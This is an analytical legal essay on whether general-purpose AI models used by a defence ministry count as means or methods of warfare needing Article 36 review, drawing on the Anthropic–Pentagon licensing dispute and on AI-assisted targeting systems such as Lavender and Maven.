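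The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, covers only weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It expressly excludes decision-support systems and weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to predefined targets. If the model only steers the drone to a target that an operator has chosen, the paper does not cover the drone, but the ministry must still review it as a weapon.

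The ICRC treats the review of autonomous weapons as a legal duty under Article 36. It adds that the general duty to respect humanitarian law requires all parties to a conflict to determine whether they can use their weapons, means and methods lawfully. Because a reviewer must be able to anticipate how a weapon will operate, the ICRC concludes that the weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable. A general-purpose model that chose the drone's targets would have difficulty meeting this standard, because even its developers learn much of what it can do only by testing it. The ICRC also argues that states need a treaty as well as reviews, because they disagree about which limits follow from existing law.

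In 2026 the ICRC concentrated on that treaty. In August it sent its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to the group that discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The ICRC supported draft rules that would require states to test these weapons in realistic and varied conditions, and proposed a ban on those that target people. The paper does not mention Article 36, decision-support systems or general-purpose models. In October the ICRC's chief legal officer again called on states to establish rules on autonomous weapons (Droege, 2026, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must*). Such a treaty would apply to the ministry's drone if the model chose the targets. It would probably not cover software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, and any review of it would still depend on Article 36 or on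 the ministry's willingness to follow the ICRC's advice.

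## The model, the system built on it, or its use: what is being classified

The ICRC's recommendations apply to systems and to what armed forces do with them. A lawyer who wants to keep the model itself outside Article 36 can argue along the same lines, in three steps:

1. Equipment is a means of warfare because of its role in fighting.
2. A general-purpose model has no fixed role when a state buys it.
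3. The label therefore belongs to a system built on the model, or to a use of the model, and not to the model itself.

The model is not a method of warfare either, because a method is a way of fighting and a model is a thing. On this argument, the ministry owes a review when it starts work on the armed drone but not when it licenses the model for paperwork. That result is sensible, but the argument has two difficulties. A buyer often knows a good deal about how it will use what it buys, and a model that serves five purposes may have a fault that nobody looks for in any of them.

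Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, reach a similar position from outside legal scholarship. After surveying military AI from intelligence processing to office administration, they conclude that regulation should target particular systems and their applications rather than "AI" as such. They draw on the defence writer Paul Scharre's comparison of AI to electricity, computers and the internal combustion engine. It makes more sense to ask whether an electrified fence is lawful in war than whether electricity is.

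Few ministries buy a bare model, however. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a general-purpose model is typically the core of a larger system, and it can often serve as a system by itself once the developer has added a chat interface and trained it to follow instructions. The ministry's clerks use a product of this kind, so the ministry acquired an AI system on the first day, though one for office work.

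### Equipment and its role

McClelland's mine-clearing vehicle is a means of warfare because of what it does for an attack, which fits the claim that a thing's role determines whether it is a means of warfare. Weapons fit this claim less well. A nerve agent in a sealed bunker may never play a part in any fighting, yet it is a weapon because somebody designed it to kill. According to Biller and Schmitt, design is what makes something a weapon.

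This makes little difference to a general-purpose model, whose maker designed it for many kinds of task, not for injuring people. It would matter for a model a company trained from the start to guide munitions. That model would have a military purpose before any army bought it, and a reviewer could treat it like any other guidance component.

The armed force must also have given the equipment that role. If a sergeant under fire asks the office assistant for the range of a mortar, the assistant has helped with an attack, but the ministry hasn't adopted it for that purpose. If such use were enough, almost anything a soldier carries would be a means of warfare. But if all the mortar crews in a brigade did the same and their commanders knew, the practice would look a lot like the "structural" use that Buchan requires for a method.

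### What a purchase reveals

A reviewer cannot tell from a model's weights whether it will be used in an office or an artillery headquarters. But Article 36 applies when a state acquires something, and the arrangements around a purchase usually indicate something about its purpose.

The contract may list tasks and users, but its practical details can be more informative than its description of the product. The ministry's contract mentions only staff paperwork. If it also pays for a version that runs in a vehicle without an outside connection, or for support staff with clearance to enter an operations room, the ministry probably plans other uses too.

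Fine-tuning can be stronger evidence of what the ministry wants from the model, because somebody has to choose the training examples. Training it on thousands of past letters shows that the ministry wants better letters. If the ministry instead uses labelled images of armoured vehicles, it wants a model that can recognise them, and it will find it hard to claim later that it did not expect the model to do so.

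The network on which the ministry installs the model is weaker evidence, since a secret network also carries routine traffic such as leave requests. The model's permissions are more useful evidence. If the model can read from or write to the targeting database, the ministry probably installed it to help with targeting.

Suppliers also make versions for particular customers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an example in a case about Claude, the general-purpose model of the American company Anthropic. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the commercial version, which refused some of their requests. Defence users had "Claude Gov", a set of models for national security work, whose monitoring recorded risk scores but could not intervene. A state that orders a national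 security version gives some evidence of its plans, although intelligence agencies and armed forces also have paperwork to do.

American procurement law already sorts information technology by use. Its category of "national security systems" includes systems used for intelligence activities or for the command and control of forces, and equipment integral to a weapon. The category exists to protect these systems from sabotage and is much wider than "means of warfare". Even so, it shows that officials can ask what a piece of software is for when they buy it. The ministry could easily add a question about Article 36 to a purchasing form that asks this.

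So a model's weights have no fixed role, but buyers often acquire the model for a particular one. Some purchases leave the role open, especially a licence for every branch of a ministry to use the model however it finds useful.

### Trucks, operating systems and satellite navigation

Armed forces have long bought products that serve both offices and combat units, and comparisons with these products help to test the argument.

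An army that mounts rocket launchers on ten trucks does not need to review its whole truck fleet, and in the same way the ministry does not need to label every copy of its model because of one drone. But mounting a launcher takes a workshop, parts and authorization, so the change is easy to see, whereas turning an office assistant into a tool for ranking targets may take a paragraph of instructions and access to some data. The model might also choose the target, while a truck has no influence on what its launcher aims at.

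An operating system is a closer match, because the same one may run on a payroll computer and on a console that controls artillery fire. A reviewer of the console would want to know that the operating system was reliable there, but would not have to judge it for every other use. However, an operating system mostly manages memory, files and timing for other programs, and those programs work out the answers. A well-written program should calculate the same aim point on a rival operating system, whereas replacing the model behind a target list would probably change the list. Operating systems also tend to fail visibly, by freezing or crashing, while a model can produce a fluent paragraph that is wrong.

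Satellite navigation is a closer comparison still, since a taxi and a guided bomb may rely on the same signals, and the bomb acts on the information it receives. A reviewer would treat the receiver and its accuracy as part of the bomb. One difference is that the United States built GPS for its armed forces, so its role in fighting was never in doubt. Another is that engineers can measure the error of a navigation signal in metres, and that figure is useful to both a parcel firm and an air force. A model has no such figure, so a reviewer can learn very little from its error rate on letters about how often it will mistake a bus for a tank. Each new task therefore needs its own tests.

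These comparisons support leaving the base product without a label, but they are poor guides to how much notice the ministry will have of a new use and how much of one review it can reuse in the next.

### Normal or expected use

Under Article 36, a reviewer must look beyond the stated purpose of a purchase, but only as far as the normal or expected use the state anticipates when it does the review. The ICRC's commentary excludes misuse outside that use. Without this limit no rifle would pass, since a soldier can shoot a prisoner with any of them.

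Nearly every use of a rifle is either expected use or misuse. A general-purpose model has many other proper uses that the product supports but nobody in the ministry has thought of yet, such as ranking targets with a model bought for paperwork. Ranking targets this way is not misuse in the commentary's sense, because it is not unlawful in itself, so the rule on misuse does not excuse the ministry from considering it. But it is hard to call a use expected if nobody has planned it.

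A state might say that it expects only the uses it has written down, but a ministry could then avoid difficult questions by keeping the paperwork short. A critic might say that the buyer of an all-purpose product expects it to be used for all purposes, but no reviewer could assess them all.

A better approach is to ask how a well-informed official would expect this ministry to use the model. The official would look at who will use it, what data and software it can reach, what the units have been asking for, and what other armed forces do with similar products. If the licence is for the personnel office, the reviewer need not consider drones. If the same licence goes to an artillery headquarters, and other armies are known to rank targets with similar models, the reviewer should consider target ranking even though the contract mentions only paperwork.

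The treaty does not spell out this test, and a government could defend a narrower one. But under a narrower test, commanders would more often receive tools that no lawyer has considered for the intended use. The test also suggests that an approval should list the uses the reviewer examined. Buchan argues that reviews should help inform commanders how they can lawfully use AI on the battlefield, and such a list would do so. A unit planning a different use could then see that the approval does not cover it and that it may need a new review.

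### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court after failing to agree on this kind of wording. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, and the cases depend on procurement law and the US Constitution, so no judge has had to decide whether Claude is a means of warfare. The dispute still shows what a reviewer could learn from the terms of a licence.

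The California court's order sets out the background. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for the department was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not drop the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

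Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also believed that a promise to keep surveillance within the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said that military decisions belonged to the department, not to private companies, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

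The department objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful military operations. At a meeting in February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said the company had expected the department to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An army can reasonably worry about depending on software whose maker might object at a bad moment, even with good intentions.

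In April, NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the Pentagon said it did not intend either of the prohibited uses of Claude.

After Anthropic refused the clause, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The courts have reached different results on them:

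- On 27 August the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It rests on a 2018 law that, as the majority read it, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, whatever the motive.

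Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Washington court's majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the 2018 law targeted subversive and deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product.

The rulings also differ on how much control Anthropic has. The California court found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the usage policy was purely a matter of contract. The Washington majority replied, in effect, that the department will need newer versions and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. Both points are correct, and the second applies to any state that relies on a supplier for updates.

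The Washington designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it up. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal the California ruling.

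### What such terms show about expected use

The list of permitted uses would be the most useful part of a policy like Anthropic's for a reviewer in a state that has joined the Protocol. If a ministry's licence expressly allows offensive cyber operations, the ministry could hardly claim that it expected only office work. The licence does not prove that any unit will carry out such operations, but it gives the reviewer enough reason to ask whether one will.

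A prohibition is more ambiguous. It shows that both parties considered the use, and if the buyer accepts it, that is some evidence that the buyer does not expect to go ahead. But Anthropic's restrictions were only contract terms. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used its model. A reviewer who relied on such a clause would be relying on the ministry's own discipline, and would do better to ask for an internal order with the same prohibition.

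Hegseth's instruction puts the phrase "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, whether the service drafts letters or picks out vehicles in drone footage, so the phrase is weak evidence of what a particular purchase is for. It is more natural to read it as the buyer keeping its options open, though a supplier's lawyer might read it as proof that the buyer expects every lawful use. The reviewer therefore has to look at other evidence, such as the users, the data and the permissions.

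The phrase cannot replace a review either. It permits the buyer to do what is lawful, but for a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires the state to determine what is lawful. A ministry that signed such a clause and skipped the review would not have determined which uses the clause permits.

Negotiations can also produce evidence about the technology. If a supplier says its model is not reliable enough to run a lethal autonomous weapon, a reviewer should not dismiss the warning without a good reason, whether or not the ministry accepts a contractual ban. The supplier has probably seen more of the model's failures than anyone else. It may still be overcautious, and the ministry may have test results that contradict the warning.

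### System or use?

If the label does not apply to the model, it could apply to the system built on it or to the system's use. Wood and colleagues observe that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether using it is permissible, and that the context usually matters much more. An Article 36 reviewer needs to look at both the system and its use.

Suppose several battalions receive a daily digest from the ministry's model, and a general then orders the artillery to fire on any position that the digest reports two days in a row. The software hasn't changed, but the digest now determines where shells land. A reviewer who classified only systems would still see an office product. But the general's order is a new, settled way of using artillery, so it is a method of warfare that needs review.

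Classification should not rest on use alone either, because the armed drone with the model on board is a weapon before anyone flies it, and the duty to review it begins during development. The treaty covers both what a force builds or buys ("weapon" and "means") and how it fights ("method").

### A fault in the shared model

One objection to classifying only systems and uses is that lawyers would then review only systems with a role in fighting, never the model, and a flaw in the model might go unnoticed. Suppose the ministry's model was trained on very little text in a regional dialect, and it translates an everyday word for a group of guests as a word for a squad of fighters. The mistake gets into the intelligence digest and the target list. The clerks' version has the same flaw, but it doesn't affect their letters, which are not in that dialect.

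A reviewer must examine a component inside each system to which it is integral. The Dutch and Swiss governments apply this rule to a targeting sensor in a missile, and it works equally well for a model. Whoever reviews a target-ranking system has to test the model in that system, on data like the data it will receive. This means repeating some work, but a fault that is harmless in one system may be deadly in another.

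The reply answers the claim that no one would examine the model at all, but it deals less well with mistakes that two uses share. An officer who doubts an entry on the target list may check it against the digest, find the same group of fighters there and approve the strike, believing that two sources agree when one model has made the same mistake twice. A reviewer who tested only the target list could measure how often it was wrong without noticing that the officer's main way of catching errors did not work.

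The ministry can deal with this without calling the model a means of warfare. It can keep one file of the model's test results and known faults that every reviewer can use, and each reviewer can ask where else the users of a system get their information. Some central testing already happens in the United States. According to the California court, cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before it enters operational use, partly with prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The testing is technical, so a lawyer would still have to decide what the results mean for a particular use.

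The ministry cannot leave the job to the supplier. Sari and Evans point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that industry now drives much of military AI development but has no obligation to make its products comply with that law.

### Staff paperwork

Drafting letters, forms and duty rosters is neither a means nor a method of warfare under any of the competing definitions, because it has no direct effect on the force's ability to attack and is not a way of fighting. The ministry therefore does not have to conduct a review when it licenses the model for this purpose. The duty of constant care for civilians still applies to its military operations, so an office that uses the model to draft evacuation notices for a town has to make sure the notices are correct.

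The difficult cases are documents that look routine but lead to an attack. Suppose a clerk uses the model to lay out a fire order, with coordinates that an officer has supplied. An error by the model could send shells to the wrong street, but so could a typing error in a word processor, which nobody would call a means of warfare. If the model instead fills in the coordinates from recent intelligence reports, it has done what McClelland describes as producing a target solution. On his reading, software that the army uses in this way is a means of warfare, even though the finished document looks the same.

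The ministry could keep the two apart by giving the office version no access to intelligence or targeting data. It could also keep a short record of what the office version is for. An official could write this in a few minutes, and a year later the weapons reviewers could compare it with what the branches are doing.

### Intelligence summaries

Summaries are harder to classify because McClelland leaves out systems that pass on information without changing its content, and a summary does change it. The model selects which of several hundred reports to include, merges accounts that seem to describe the same event, and drops details. It might accurately summarise the same patrol report as "twelve men gathered at a farm" or as "a group of suspected fighters assembled at a farm", and the two leave different impressions. Wood and colleagues warn that such framing can undermine careful judgement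 when people rely on decision-support systems.

They place such systems in a well-known model of military decisions, a loop in which people observe, orient, decide and act. Systems that process intelligence mainly help with observing and orienting. Others help with the decision itself by generating and ranking options. Summaries from the first kind of system are some distance from an attack, which is a reason not to treat all of them as means of warfare, but that distance can be short. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors. According to Palantir, users can ask it questions in plain English and set rules for alerts. An analyst might use it to follow the repair of a harbour, and a strike unit might use it to learn at once when a certain type of vehicle enters a valley.

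For the ministry's model, the answer depends on who asks for the summary and what they do with it.

| What the model produces | Who receives it | Means of warfare? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly summary of the enemy's supply problems | Planning staff | No |
| Daily digest of patrol reports and intercepts | Commanders and analysts | Generally not |
| Summary of everything known about one building | Targeting cell | Yes for Buchan, unclear for McClelland |
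| Alert that a vehicle of a given type is at a certain place | Strike unit | Yes for Buchan, and probably for McClelland |

Boothby would say no to all four as long as the software is not part of a particular weapon, because none of them delivers force. Buchan's test is whether a system processes information for use in targeting. That covers the summary of the building and the alert. It should not be stretched to the daily digest just because a commander may find a target in it. Newspapers and weather reports also help commanders find targets, and a test that includes them is too broad to be useful. A more sensible test is whether the ministry has given the summary a regular place in choosing or attacking targets.

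The ministry's ordinary digest is therefore not a means of warfare, and Article 36 does not require a review of it. Because the digest could still contribute to civilian deaths, the ministry would be wise to follow the ICRC's advice and review it anyway. There may also be a legal basis for doing so. A contribution to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) argues that the general duty in Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions suits capabilities that do not fit neatly into "weapon, means or method". Article 1 does not use those words, and it applies both before and after a capability enters service. But it does not specify when a review is due or what it should cover, so a government could probably do very little and still claim to have met the duty.

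A review of the digest could be modest. The reviewer would check how often the model invents or omits a report, whether it marks uncertain information as uncertain, and whether a reader can trace each line to its original source. The ministry could then tell its units in writing that nobody may attack based on the digest alone. If a targeting cell later asks for a version that names buildings, the request should go to the weapons reviewers before the model produces the first list.

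## Models that help choose targets

Lawyers disagree most about the ministry's third use of its model, ranking targets. The model produces a list, an officer decides what to attack, and a gun or an aircraft does the damage. Some lawyers think the officer's decision separates the software from the attack, making it just one more source of advice. Others think a tool that shows a force where to strike is a means of warfare, or part of a method, whoever gives the order.

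The debate has mostly been about systems that Israel used in Gaza and the United States used against Iran. Neither state is party to the Protocol, so Article 36 did not bind them. But states bound by it are buying similar technology. Britain is spending more than £1 billion on a "Digital Targeting Web", which Sari and Evans describe as connecting sensors and weapons so that forces can choose and strike targets faster.

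### Lavender and Gospel

Israel reportedly used three systems, Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy?, in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Buchan describes them using press and human rights reports. Lavender combines intelligence data to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as possible bombing targets. Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. Where's Daddy? tracks people who are already targets to their homes, where the military considers them easier to hit than in a tunnel or bunker.

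In Buchan's account, people make all the decisions. Analysts check whether the person Lavender has marked is a lawful target, senior intelligence officers decide whom to attack, and planners choose the time, place and weapon.

Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, refer to reports that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that speed, one officer could check the whole list in about five working weeks, compared with about six years at 20 minutes per name.

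These figures are hard to verify because they come from an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* that relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify people as militants and has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Buchan's description of the human checks on Lavender comes from the same article, so it is not independent evidence that the checks were thorough.

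With Gospel, an operator formally authorises each strike, but the system is reportedly set up to keep the step from recommendation to attack short. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) warn in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that such an arrangement could come close to automated targeting even if a human remains formally in control.

### Maven in the war against Iran

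Palantir's Maven Smart System shows battlefield data, intelligence reports and surveillance footage on one map and uses AI to detect possible targets. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project for sorting video footage. Unlike the Israeli systems Buchan describes, it includes a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude, so it is the closest real case to the ministry's target list.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A few days later, the Washington Post reported on Maven's role in the campaign (reprinted in the Pakistani newspaper The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026). The Post wrote that Maven, "powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets" and gave their locations (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*). GZERO Media reported that the model also recommended which weapon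 to use, and that a human made the final decision.

It is unclear how much of this was Claude's work. Defense One (2026) disputed the simpler accounts and noted that the chatbot is only one part of Maven. Some of the strikes that Maven supported may therefore not have involved Claude. Shoker and Dorsey agree that language models came late to US military targeting, which has used image recognition since 2021, but they write that language models did help to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

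The figures for the campaign are better documented, but they count targets struck, which is not the same as targets that software proposed:

- US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).
- After three weeks they were hitting 300 to 500 a day, according to an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which Al-Monitor cites.
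- By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures that Vision of Humanity reports. That is a little over 300 a day.

Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits its AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day. This is about three times the average number struck each day. The figure may cover only the opening day, or the systems may have proposed many targets that nobody attacked. Knowing how many proposals officers rejected would help to show which explanation is right, and a reviewer would learn more from that number than from the number of strikes.

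It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to the software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, when Maven did not exist. The two comparisons must be using different measures. The opening day is a poor guide to how fast people were checking targets, because planners may have prepared many of the targets long before.

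On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Defense One reported 175 deaths. A UN mission counted 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but in late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

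Al-Monitor cites media reports that the school's building had once been part of a military complex. If the target records were out of date, people working without AI could have made the same mistake. A reviewer would want to know whether anyone looked at a recent image of the building before the launch, and whether the pace left time to do so. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

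### Means of warfare, or at least a method

Buchan concludes that all three Israeli systems are means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions. He relies on McClelland's definition and on a 2017 report by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose test is whether a system processes information for use in targeting. Lavender and Gospel meet this test because they help operators find enemy fighters and buildings, but software that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate does not.

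The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. McClelland requires a direct effect, but Boulanin and Verbruggen's test does not, and a targeting staff uses much information that makes little difference to any attack. Buchan could have relied on McClelland alone. McClelland's inclusion of software that calculates a target solution already suggests that a system can be a means of warfare even if somebody else makes the decision.

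Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, reaches a similar result with less emphasis on the word "means". According to Buchan, she implies that decision-support systems can be means of warfare but concludes that what matters is that they are at least methods. Her chapter *Article 36* (2022) proposes reviewing an item if it meets four criteria:

- It poses a challenge to the application of humanitarian law.
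- It is integral to military decision-making.
- It has a significant impact on military operations.
- It contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

In a blog post for the ICRC, Klonowska (2022) gives the example of software that matches faces from a drone's camera with a database of suspected terrorists. The software never fires anything, but if it misidentifies some women more often than other people, soldiers who come to rely on it may attack the wrong people. She argues that such a system takes part in the "co-production of hostilities" along with the soldiers and commanders who use it.

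Klonowska's first criterion is a little circular, because a state may not know whether a system challenges the law until it has reviewed the system. The criterion works better as a quick screening question. A government could also object that her criteria do not appear in the treaty, although she derives them from how states have understood the treaty's terms.

The choice between "means" and "method" affects when the ministry has to act. If the ranking software is a means, the duty arises when the ministry starts to develop or acquire it. If the software is only part of a method, the duty arises when the ministry starts to study or adopt a new way of choosing targets. Treating the software as part of a method is useful when the ministry already has the model, because a targeting cell can adopt a new procedure without buying anything. But the duty is then easier to evade, because a new procedure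 may go unrecorded for months.

Buchan cites a 2023 article by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders in support of his view, but that article is about autonomous weapons. Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, also has a different reason for widening reviews. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), he argues that if a machine performs a task governed by the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions, the reviewer has to test whether it can perform that task lawfully in realistic conditions.

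This reasoning can extend to decision support. A model that sorts buildings into military and civilian ones performs part of the task that the rule on distinction requires, whether or not it also fires a weapon. But Copeland wrote about how to review weapons that already need a review. His approach gives a good reason to want a review of Lavender but does not show that the treaty requires one. To show that, a lawyer would still have to interpret "means" or "method" to include models like Lavender.

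The ICRC supports part of Buchan's conclusion, since it treats software that influences how a force uses its weapons as part of a method of warfare. But Blanchard and Bruun consider it unclear how far decision-support systems need review, and they note that states and experts have not yet addressed the question systematically.

### What Sari and Evans decide

Sari and Evans seem to take the opposite view. They discuss a fictional case from teaching cards that the British defence ministry's research laboratory helped develop. In the case, an AI system recommends courses of action to a commander, who orders an urgent strike. The data or analysis on civilian movements turns out to be wrong, and the strike kills too many civilians.

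They conclude that the system is neither a means nor a method of attack. It is not a means because nobody designed it to cause physical harm and no weapon needs it to work. It is not a method because it does not define how the force delivers the strike. They compare it to a computer used to prepare slides for a targeting meeting. However, they accept that there would be a reasonable case for calling the system a method if other units struck its nominations "without any intervening decision-making stages", because an automated decision to attack would then be a distinct way of attacking.

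All of this concerns Article 57, which requires attackers to take precautions in choosing "means and methods of attack". Sari and Evans ask whether the commander's choice to use the system falls under that duty. They mention Article 36 only later, when they discuss the rules for governments and companies developing technology. They explain that an Article 36 review may be required if the government funds a company's work, but not if the company develops something independently. They do not say whether a decision-support system is a means or method of warfare for that review.

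Using a system that helps choose targets can, like jamming, be a method of warfare without being a method of attack, so it would be wrong to cite Sari and Evans as saying that such systems need no review. When the part of Article 57 on methods of attack does not apply, the commander's other duties in attack remain, as they stress, but when Article 36 does not apply, the state may never check the system.

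Sari and Evans also write that a commander who relies on the system's recommendations without good reason to trust them might as well flip a coin. They add that using an AI system in this way may be a method of combat that the force cannot direct at a specific military objective, which Article 51 prohibits. So even on their account, the way people rely on a decision-support system can amount to a method under another article of the Protocol, although the commander still takes the decision.

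### How much depends on the facts

The writers agree more about some cases than their labels suggest. If officers approve whatever appears on the list, Buchan calls the software a means, Klonowska calls it at least a method, and Sari and Evans may call the arrangement a method, because the human decision has become a formality. The main dispute in this case is over what the officers actually do. If officers investigate each target thoroughly, Buchan still calls the software a means, but Sari and Evans call it neither a means nor a method of attack. This disagreement is about how direct the software's contribution must be for it to count as either, so knowing more about what the officers do cannot resolve it.

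The most often quoted figure is the number of seconds per target, which is easy to misread as the time spent checking each one. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds. A single team could not have seriously checked them all at that rate, but if 50 teams worked in parallel, each could have spent more than an hour on each of its targets. The public figures for Iran do not show how many people were checking targets.

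What the officer looks at also matters. An officer who spends 20 minutes rereading a model's summary may learn less than one who spends a minute on recent video. Shoker and Dorsey warn that language models can be wrong while sounding confident, and that developers often optimise them for user engagement, which can encourage people to defer to them. A model can also give convincing reasons for a bad recommendation, so an officer who reads only those reasons has no independent check on it.

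The ministry could measure some of this before using the list in a war. During an exercise, it could add known civilian buildings to the list and count how many the officers catch, first at a relaxed pace and then under pressure. A high approval rate alone would prove little, because it could mean that the list is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

How much checking the law requires also depends on the circumstances. Sari and Evans note that a headquarters attacking planned targets at a time of its choosing can verify them to a higher standard than a patrol that has just been ambushed. The patrol may have only twenty seconds to check a target, but such a short check is much harder to justify when a name has been on a list for a week.

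Commanders may also have reasons to check less than they planned. Sari and Evans explain that staff who cannot rely on a system may have to review the available intelligence themselves, which slows them to human speed and makes the system much less useful. Militaries often buy such systems to save time, so in a busy war staff may soon stop following a careful written procedure.

A rule that requires a review only if the human decision is a formality is hard to apply, because Article 36 requires the state to act before it fields the software, when nobody yet knows how carefully officers will use it. A ministry that waited to find out would usually not decide whether to review until after the first strikes. It makes more sense to review the ranking software in any case, examine how officers use the list as part of that review, and set conditions based on what is known about their work.

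### Maps and spreadsheets

One objection to a wide reading of Article 36 is that it would require legal reviews of ordinary tools. Officers use maps, weather forecasts, spreadsheets and telephones to help choose targets. If everything that contributes information to targeting is a means of warfare, a ministry would have to review all of these. Reviewers are few, and they would have less time to review weapons such as missiles.

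Klonowska asks what the item does to the information. A video feed shows a street and leaves the viewer to decide what is in it, while target recognition software interprets the picture and identifies one of the vehicles as a rocket launcher. She would review the software because it gives people information they can act on directly, but only if the force intends to use it to support critical military decisions. Buchan excludes terrain maps and navigation software, which leads to much the same line.

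This deals with most of the examples, although the line is not exact. A digital map also filters information when it leaves out small buildings as the user zooms out. If an officer writes a spreadsheet formula that scores each building by distance, size and recent activity, and the artillery attacks the buildings in order of score, the spreadsheet is doing what the ministry's model does. It should then need a review as well, at least if the force adopts it as a regular way of choosing targets. That would be a small burden, because a reviewer could read the formula in an afternoon. Testing a language model that ranks buildings for reasons nobody can read off its weights would take much longer.

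Sari and Evans rely on human decision as the dividing line for Article 57, but they admit that the boundary between supporting human judgement and replacing it is "at best fluid". If a commander accepts the system's estimate that no civilians are present, it is hard to say whether the system has supported the commander's judgement or replaced it. This weakens the argument, which supporters of a narrow reading might make, that a human decision is a clearer dividing line.

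Another objection is that human analysts also draw up target lists, and nobody reviews them under Article 36. But armies control analysts in other ways, through training, orders and discipline, and a commander can ask an analyst how they know something. A model's answer to that question may have little to do with how it produced the list. The model can also repeat the same error in every headquarters that uses it.

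A wide reading might also delay software that protects civilians. Shoker and Dorsey describe a "civilian environment layer" that the US Defense Department says it developed for Maven, and an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent in an army exercise. But software that wrongly shows an area as empty may do more harm than having none, because the commander will feel safe in attacking. The fictional strike in Sari and Evans's article goes wrong for this kind of reason. A ministry could review protective tools first, but it should not exempt them from review.

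### Ranking targets with three levels of human involvement

The ministry's targeting cell could use the ranked list in several ways, and the different tests give the following results.

| What happens to the list | Buchan | Klonowska | Sari and Evans, on Article 57 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts investigate each target from original sources, then an officer decides | Means | At least a method | Neither |
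| An officer approves each entry within seconds, relying on the model's reasons | Means | At least a method | Possibly a method |
| Artillery fires at each entry unless somebody stops it | Means, or part of a weapon system | At least a method | Probably a method |

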